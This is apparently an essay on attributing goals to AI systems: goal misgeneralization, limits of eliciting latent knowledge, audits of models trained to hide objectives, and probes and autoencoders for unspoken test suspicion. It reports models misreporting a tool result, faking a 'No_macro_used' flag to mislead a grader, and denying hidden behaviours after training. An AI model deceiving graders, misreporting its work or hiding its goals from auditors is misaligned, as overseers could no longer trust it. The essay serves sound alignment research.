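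The colour grid doesn't explain everything. How strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Some agents were also very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Most of the agents offered the original choice strongly preferred the gem to the red line, which counts against treating the learned goal as a random draw from the compatible set. For some agents, "colour or shape?" was also a poor question, because their goal was closer to "whatever is bright in the green grid", a description that a person writing labels would be unlikely to think of.

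### The goal on the last day of training

The CoinRun agent's behaviour in training fit two goals equally well, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. Researchers then tested it on levels where they had moved the coin. They didn't train it on those levels first, so its weights were the same during the test as at the end of training. If its goal became definite only when the coin was moved, it did so without any change in the agent.

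A more plausible claim is that an agent's goal can be indefinite because its tendencies are mixed. The agent in the monster game is one example. The CoinRun agent may be another, since it missed misplaced coins less often than an agent that couldn't see them would have. "It wants to get to the end" is therefore only roughly right. But this indeterminacy existed before and after the test, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent had yet faced conditions in which the possible goals would lead to different behavior.

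Theories on which content depends on what training selected for seem at first to imply that the agent's goal was the coin all along. The scoring program checked whether the agent had reached the coin, and running right led to reward only because the coin was there. On this view, the agent makes a mistake when it runs past the coin.

Suppose a second training run uses the same random numbers, but its scoring program awards 10 points for reaching the coin's position and never checks for a coin. Every point arrives at the same moment as in the first run, so training produces an identical network. An externalist could accept that the two networks have different goals, just as the twin models on Earth and Twin Earth have features about different liquids. But that difference would not help predict what either agent will do. If selection depends only on which behaviour led to points, it favours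 neither the coin nor the end of the level as the goal's content, because the two were perfectly correlated in training.

The monster game is a problem for this theory even without a perfect correlation. The agent earned points in training for apples and never for shields, so training presumably selected for eating apples and staying safe. But the agent kept collecting shields when no threats remained.

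One could instead say that later use settles what a trained goal is, much as Cappelen and Dever make the meaning of a system's output depend partly on how people use it. Suppose a developer makes two copies of the CoinRun agent on the last day of training. One customer uses a copy to collect coins, on levels where they are always at the end. Another uses a copy to find the quickest way through levels with coins scattered about. On this view, the copies already had different goals on the day they were made, even though they were exactly alike, and nobody could have known what those goals were until the customers started using them.

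It is more natural to say that later events can change a goal. In the last chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever discuss a bank's loan program whose content shifts with the feedback it receives. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that seems to change its goal because it keeps learning as it acts. The agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned it more points, so its experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". It then became good enough to cut down every tree in most of its environments, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave some trees standing. Because the later training changed its weights, the agent's eventual restraint is no evidence that it was aiming for sustainability from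 the start.

The remaining view is that the finished network's dispositions settle the goal, whether or not anyone knows what they are. When training ended, the network already determined where the CoinRun agent would run if the coin were elsewhere, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. The colour experiments also support this view. Agents with the same kind of training behaved differently when the choice changed, so the difference had to be in the networks.

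Dispositions don't fully settle content, however. The agent may run past the coin because the coin isn't its goal, or because it fails to recognise a coin that isn't beside a wall. In the second case, it has the intended goal and a poor coin detector. Its path could be the same either way, which is a version of the disjunction problem. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that people could quickly tune it to do the task well. But a little tuning could change an agent's goal or repair its detector, so passing this test doesn't show whether the goal or the detector caused the failure.

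The dispositional view is still the most useful of these for a developer, because it lets people investigate the agent's goal before conditions change and predict what harm a wrong answer would do. When the dispositions are mixed, or fit both a strange goal and a faulty detector, the developer can describe them directly without attributing a single goal to the agent.

### Labels and reports made before the change

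Suppose a researcher had tried to label the CoinRun agent's goal at the end of training. A feature that is active whenever the coin comes into view is also active whenever the end wall does, so "coin" and "end of the level" would get the same score on every recorded level. The same happened with "city names" and "capital cities" on the corpus without Milan. A language model writing the label would probably choose "coin", because games like this are usually about coins.

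The network's internals can still provide evidence that is missing from its recorded behaviour. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most affected the critic's estimate. The maps measure how the estimate would respond to slight changes in the image, so they can be made without moving the coin. They highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. When the researchers compared images with and without a coin, the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

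Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to reach it, a reasonable conclusion from this evidence. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The label "wall" therefore described what the critic valued but didn't predict what the agent would do.

If the agent could talk, it might say on the last day of training that it was trying to get the coin. But if it had learned to describe its goal from the same levels, "I'm going for the coin" and "I'm going to the end" would both have matched its behaviour every time. It might also say "coin" because people describe the game that way. The report would be evidence for the coin only if the agent were less likely to give it when its goal was the end of the level, and nothing in the training levels ensures that.

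A label that matches the model's self-report adds little evidence, because both came from cases where the coin was always at the end, and they could agree on "coin" for that reason alone. The researcher learns something new only if the label or the report is based on something other than those cases.

Shah and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as "*x* + *y* − 3", by asking for their values and then giving the answer. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate "6 + 2", it replied "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known. If someone had asked for its goal beforehand, either of two answers would have fitted all ten examples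 and the instructions: "to work out the answer, asking for whatever I don't know" or "to ask at least one question and then work out the answer".

A better question for a model that can talk is what it would do in a case that separates the goals, such as a level with the coin halfway along. Its answer could still be wrong, and Blandfort and Pawar's results give little reason to expect accuracy, but the researcher can build the level and check. Researchers can also test labels on edited levels before the agent meets any in use. Either method can then settle more than the training cases did, because the edited levels deliberately break the correlation found in training.

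### Why correct feedback may not produce honest answers

Training a model to answer questions honestly, and then asking about its goals, may not avoid these difficulties. Eliciting latent knowledge is the general problem of training a capable system to report what it believes, including about things the people asking can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that certain kinds of training can't guarantee such reports, even if the feedback is never wrong.

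One of their examples is a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using feedback from a human engineer. Suppose the engineer judges every piece of code in training correctly. An honest model reports whether it believes the code is correct. Another model, which they call an evaluation simulator, predicts what the engineer would say. The two models give the same answers throughout training and get the same score. Their answers differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model reports that the code is incorrect, while the simulator reports that it is correct, even though it may well have detected the bug.

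The proof works like the CoinRun calculation at *e* = 0. Friedl and colleagues consider two goals that make the same behaviour optimal in every training condition but very different behaviour optimal elsewhere. They show that training with no bias between equally capable agents may then produce one with the wrong goal. They apply this result to the goals of answering truthfully and agreeing with the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other conditions, such training may produce the simulator.

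If the evaluator also makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, repeating those mistakes scores higher than telling the truth. Every agent with the best possible score is then a simulator.

The impossibility result depends on several assumptions, including that feedback depends only on the model's behaviour and that training is indifferent between agents that perform optimally on the training conditions. Friedl and colleagues use "indifferent" to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of these agents. The theorem therefore rules out certainty but doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. Real training is biased towards some agents over others, as the colour experiments show, and this bias might make honesty more or less likely.

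In the theorem's proof, each agent has definite beliefs and a definite way of answering in every condition. The developers just cannot tell from the model's behaviour in training which agent they have, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the model's goal is indeterminate.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. This assumption sets aside the problem of what the model's states are about. If the model has no state that corresponds to "correct code", or to "goal", it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

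The reasoning seems to extend to questions about a model's own goals, because raters can't observe those either. They can reward the answer "my goal is to help" when it matches what they believe about the model. Where the raters are right, a model that reports its goals would score the same as one that says what raters believe its goals are.

The theorem doesn't cover feedback that depends on the model's activations, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. In the code example, the simulator may represent the bug while denying it exists, so a probe for what the simulator believes could reveal the bug. But if researchers train the probe on the engineer's judgements, it may learn to detect "the engineer would call this correct", which fits those judgements equally well. To avoid this, they would need examples where they know whether the code is correct and the engineer doesn't. They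 could plant bugs themselves and keep the code that an engineer who hasn't been told about them passes as correct.

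## Checking a model's stated goals against its internal states

Researchers can train a model to have a particular goal and conceal it. Because they know the goal, they can recognize a false denial and check whether evidence from inside the model reveals the goal. They don't know an ordinary model's goals in advance, so they need other checks.

### A model trained to hide its aim

Marks and colleagues built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to test their natural language autoencoders. The model is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a model's answers during training.

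The variant first learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of them and to hide what it was doing.

An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the cause of the variant's odd habits. To win, it had to establish that the variant knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with autoencoder explanations won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time without seeing any training data. Without the explanations, they won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent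 asked the variant for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias.

That is a clear improvement, but more than four in five audits still failed. The grading may also have favoured the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an older marking scheme to give credit for internal evidence that the variant labels its own behaviour as reward-model bias, and an autoencoder that writes sentences supplies such evidence more readily than a list of features does. The explanations didn't help agents find significantly more of the habits. They also didn't help agents that could search only data from the first training stage, which included the invented documents, because these agents often found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents that could also search the later training data mostly looked there instead and did worse. The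 explanations did help these agents.

An older agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, solved the same game in 13 per cent of runs, and in 42 per cent when researchers pooled the findings of many runs. It had a different design and different tools, so these figures can't be compared with the newer ones.

Talking to a model can reveal hidden behaviour better than examining its internal states. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An agent that could only converse with the models, and was allowed ten guesses, identified the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time. Tools that generate many varied prompts raised this above 50 per cent. Interpretability tools helped less on average but made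 a large difference in some cases. In one group of models, activation oracles raised the success rate for identifying opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent.

### A reward and a faulty calculator

Nobody planted a goal in Claude Opus 4.6, so researchers had to check the explanations of its internal states in other ways. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, and the model always gave one when the system prompt offered no reward for even numbers. When a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, the model never mentioned the reward, but it appeared in the explanations, along with a suspicion that this was an alignment test. As a check, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, which made odd answers more common.

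Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the steering vector from this edit at a single token, the bracket that closes the line about the reward. A random vector had less effect. The state at that token therefore influences the choice of number.

This is weaker than showing that the model wanted the reward. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, the vector may act like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The original state could then be a belief, a record of the task instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect in each case. The model might also have taken the line of code as an instruction from whoever wrote the system prompt. But it gave even numbers more often when the reward was larger, which counts somewhat against this last reading, because reward size shouldn't much affect a model that is only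 following an instruction.

In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. A user would wrongly conclude that the tool had returned 491.

The explanation at the misreported number referred to deception and awareness that something was incorrect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed a discrepancy, since the explanations at earlier tokens contained no sign of a plan to deceive. They checked the rest of their account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. The early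 answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did.

The graph is good evidence about where 491 came from, but it doesn't test whether the model meant to mislead anyone. The conclusion about intent depends on the earlier explanations not mentioning any, which is weak evidence with this method. In a different test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, yet the explanations at neighbouring tokens didn't mention any suspicion.

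Reconstruction may also fail to check details such as the word "deception". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared true explanations with fluent rivals that changed one claim. The reconstructor from one released autoencoder favoured the true version 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so it may have done no better than chance. Those claims were about the text, which anyone can read, and claims about intentions are probably harder to check. A useful explanation may also be inaccurate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes explanations better at predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more details that the context doesn't support.

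The case for deception is stronger in a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The autoencoder's explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The case for deception doesn't depend on the autoencoder alone, because the output itself contains a false statement, and the explanations add a possible audience for it.

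### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Developers often judge a model's goals by how it behaves in staged situations, but good behaviour is less reassuring if the model suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, an autoencoder explanation of its internal states read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

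Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the explanations changed too. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the model's on 97 per cent.

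| What the researchers changed | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They compared tests with real use | More suspicion in tests | More than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests, against 4% (2 of 50) of internal coding conversations |
| They steered the model towards or away from "this is a test" | More or less suspicion | As expected in all six tests |
| They rewrote test prompts to look realistic | Less suspicion | Equal or lower in all eleven tests, with several differences small enough to be noise |

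In seven of the ten tests where the rate exceeded 5 per cent, the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 26 per cent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding, and below 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule about 50 tokens. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and such errors were independent, the share of transcripts counted as suspicious would be

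$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. It can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than the model stated openly, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the three comparisons show only that some state differs between tests and real use. A state that responds to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The objection seems right about the first and third comparisons. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone in a laboratory, which removed the exam format as well as the clue that it was a test.

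The steering comparison is less vulnerable, because the vector came from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt. But if the verbalizer mentions tests after researchers add this vector, that mainly shows that it can detect the vector, and doesn't show what the model believed without steering.

The two coding conversations that counted as suspicious were both about designing evaluations, so the idea of a test was present as a topic. Its presence doesn't show that the model thought it was being tested. Researchers could distinguish this topic from that belief by running the method on real students' exam questions and on tests that avoid exam conventions. If the explanations followed the format in both cases, the objection would succeed.

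Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the model whether a transcript came from a test. They preferred a verbalizer's explanations because a question can prompt the model to put together clues it hadn't connected at the time, and because its answer might be dishonest. A verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less information from which to draw new conclusions.

### Probes for truth and belief

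Researchers can also compare what a model asserts with the output of a probe for what it treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and similar false statements the character would have rejected. They trained the probe on ordinary true and false sentences and scaled its output so that false sentences averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

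In a separate check, the researchers made the model assert a false claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training, including self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
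| Narrow harmful training that makes a model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, and its probe figure covers only those that deny or excuse historical atrocities, where the rise was largest.

A model trained on the 300 answers almost always gave the character's name and history as its own. It spoke like someone who believed in the ether, but the probe's reading barely changed, and the model usually gave up the claim when challenged. The probe's scores also predicted which claims the model would defend. It defended about 7 per cent of claims scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27 per cent of those scoring one standard deviation above it. This relationship is modest, but it links the probe to the model's behaviour as well as to the probe's training labels.

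Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, instead of whether the model believes it. Their results give some reason to worry. After training on the 300 answers, the false claims that a character believed scored 0.43 on average, only 0.05 higher than before. They must therefore have scored nearly 0.4 before the model played any character, although ordinary false sentences average 0. The model may have been less sure that these claims are false, but a simpler explanation is that people once wrote about the ether as a fact, so sentences about it look plausible. Measuring the increase in score removes this initial difference, but character training may itself make such sentences more likely.

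In *When Role-playing*, the models asserted things that the probe scored as false. In strategic games, models' statements instead leave out information that a probe can find. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three open models on simple two-player games, a version of poker, and a party game in which one player has a secret identity. In each game, the model has to infer hidden facts, such as an opponent's card. Probes were more accurate than the models' stated estimates in four of five comparisons. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method instead of a trained probe.

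The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on many games labelled with the right answers, and the models had no such training. A probe might even have been solving the games itself. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the record of each game instead of on the activations. It estimated an opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, but it stayed near chance on questions that require more inference. The models had therefore done some of the inference, but it did not appear in their answers.

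Sobotka and colleagues call these decoded estimates beliefs in the sense used in game theory, where a belief is a set of probabilities that a player could use to choose well. They say the estimates needn't be beliefs in the philosopher's sense.

### Representing a goal without pursuing it

The same games show that a represented fact may have little influence on what a model does. If the models had chosen the best move given the decoded estimates, they would have earned more in about 95 per cent of the two-player games. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play. Part of the reason was a bias towards the letter A. The models usually chose the better move when it was called A, but did so much less reliably when it was called B.

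Steering also had limited effects. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different estimate of the opponent's strategy, the model's play moved in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In poker, one model's play moved as expected only about half the time. Results from smaller models may overstate the problem, since the gap mostly disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two possible moves, though it returned in games with three.

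A model may also need to represent a goal that it doesn't have. It needs some representation of theft to write a crime novel, advise a shopkeeper or refuse to help a thief, so an active feature for a goal doesn't establish that the model has that goal. Even a state that appears to measure value may not guide action. For example, the CoinRun agent ran straight through the wall to which its critic assigned the highest value.

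The Haiku variant's training shows how a model under audit can know what reward models supposedly prefer without pursuing it. The first stage taught the variant these preferences, and only the second taught it to act on them. A model trained only on the first stage might have produced explanations mentioning the Oxford study without putting chocolate in anything. The finished variant does add chocolate, which shows that it acts on its knowledge. Applying the same method to a first-stage model would show how much of an explanation comes from knowledge alone.

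Even adding chocolate could be a habit rather than a way to get high scores. Researchers could tell the variant that a new reward model gives lower scores to recipes with chocolate, then ask for another recipe. If the variant is aiming for high scores, it should leave the chocolate out, and if it has just learned to add chocolate, it should keep adding it. Repeating this with other preferences would test for the goal itself, because a model with only a set of habits would not adapt to new facts as a model pursuing the goal would.

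### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model aims to help its users and that it aims for their approval. A reading of its internal states says "approval", and so does the model when asked. Each source is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever goal the model has. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, the probability that the goal is approval is

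$$\frac{0.5\times0.8\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8\times0.8+0.5\times0.2\times0.2}\approx0.94$$

If the two sources always make the same errors, the second adds nothing to the first, and the probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.80$$

Most real cases will fall in between. With *ρ* as the correlation between the errors, the probability after both sources say "approval" is

$$P=\frac{0.64+0.16\rho}{0.68+0.32\rho}$$

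If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is about 86 per cent. The starting probability matters even more. If only one model in twenty aims for approval, agreement raises the probability to 46 per cent when the errors are independent and to 17 per cent when they are identical.

A verbalizer trained on feature labels is close to the second case when researchers use it to confirm those labels. If the labelling model tends to call flattery "helpfulness", the verbalizer learns to do the same.

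Natural language autoencoders aren't trained on feature labels, but they may still make some of the same errors as a model's self-reports. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so if that model was trained on a lot of text calling it helpful, the verbalizer may write "helpful" regardless of what the activation contains. The summaries that Claude wrote to start the training are another shared source of error, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

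The audit of the Haiku variant is a clear example of this weakness, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the variant and its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford study. It could have detected signs of chocolate in an activation and added the part about reward models from that stored knowledge. Autoencoders trained at a later layer provide some evidence against this. They mentioned particular preferences but not reward models, whereas a verbalizer drawing on its weights should have mentioned reward models at either layer. A better test would give the same verbalizer activations recorded while an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writes a chocolate recipe. If the explanations still mentioned reward models, that content would be coming from the verbalizer.

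Training a model on descriptions of itself creates a similar overlap. The fuller character training that Sturgeon and colleagues used ended with self-descriptions written in character. Suppose a developer trains a model on sentences such as "I care about honesty", then asks about its values and reads its activations as it answers. The training sentences could produce both the answer and an active feature for honesty, whether or not the model behaves honestly. Agreement between the two would then be little more evidence than either one alone. A truth probe trained on sentences about cities would make its own errors, separate from the model's, so its agreement with the model's answer would be stronger evidence.

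The best confirmation comes from evidence that doesn't depend on the model or the verbalizer. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's explanations described the model as treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, so researchers suspected a fault in its training data. They later found examples in the data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

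Researchers could also take many models in which they had planted goals and count how often the internal reading and the self-report were wrong about the same model. The result might not hold for goals that arise in ordinary training, but it would be better than assuming that the two methods' errors are independent.

### Training against a report or a label

A developer who dislikes what a model says about its goals can train it to say something else. *AuditBench* measured how often models confessed to hidden behaviours before and after training against confession. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from invented documents at first confessed on about 51 per cent of prompts that asked about it. The more effective of two training methods reduced this to about 2 per cent. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate fell from about 9 to 1 per cent. All 56 models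 still showed their hidden behaviours at well above the normal rate.

After such training, a denial carries almost no information. Suppose a model without the behaviour always denies having it, and a developer starts at 50 per cent. For the models trained on documents, the probability of the hidden behaviour after one denial is

$$\text{before: }\frac{0.49}{0.49+1}\approx0.33,\qquad \text{after: }\frac{0.98}{0.98+1}\approx0.49$$

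A confession would still be worth taking seriously, if false ones are rarer still. But the developer would hardly ever get one.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained against reports, but the same problem should arise when training against internal readings. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, training can lower the penalty either by making the model less deceptive or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer responds to deception, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two.

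Activations can shift this way even when nobody is training against a probe. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements changed considerably in some of their models. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 when they are identical, was about 0.58 after the narrow harmful training and 0.40 after the fuller character training. The old probe still detected the effect of the harmful training, but it missed one effect of the character training. Only a new probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected.

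Training a model to be easier to read creates a related problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes such training and judges each claim in an explanation by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. That standard does not cover whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute. A model could meet it with a clear internal representation of an approved goal that has no influence on what the model does. Likewise, rewarding a model whenever its self-report matches a label would produce agreement even where the label is wrong. After any such training, developers need to check the model with a probe or behavioural tests that were not used in the training.
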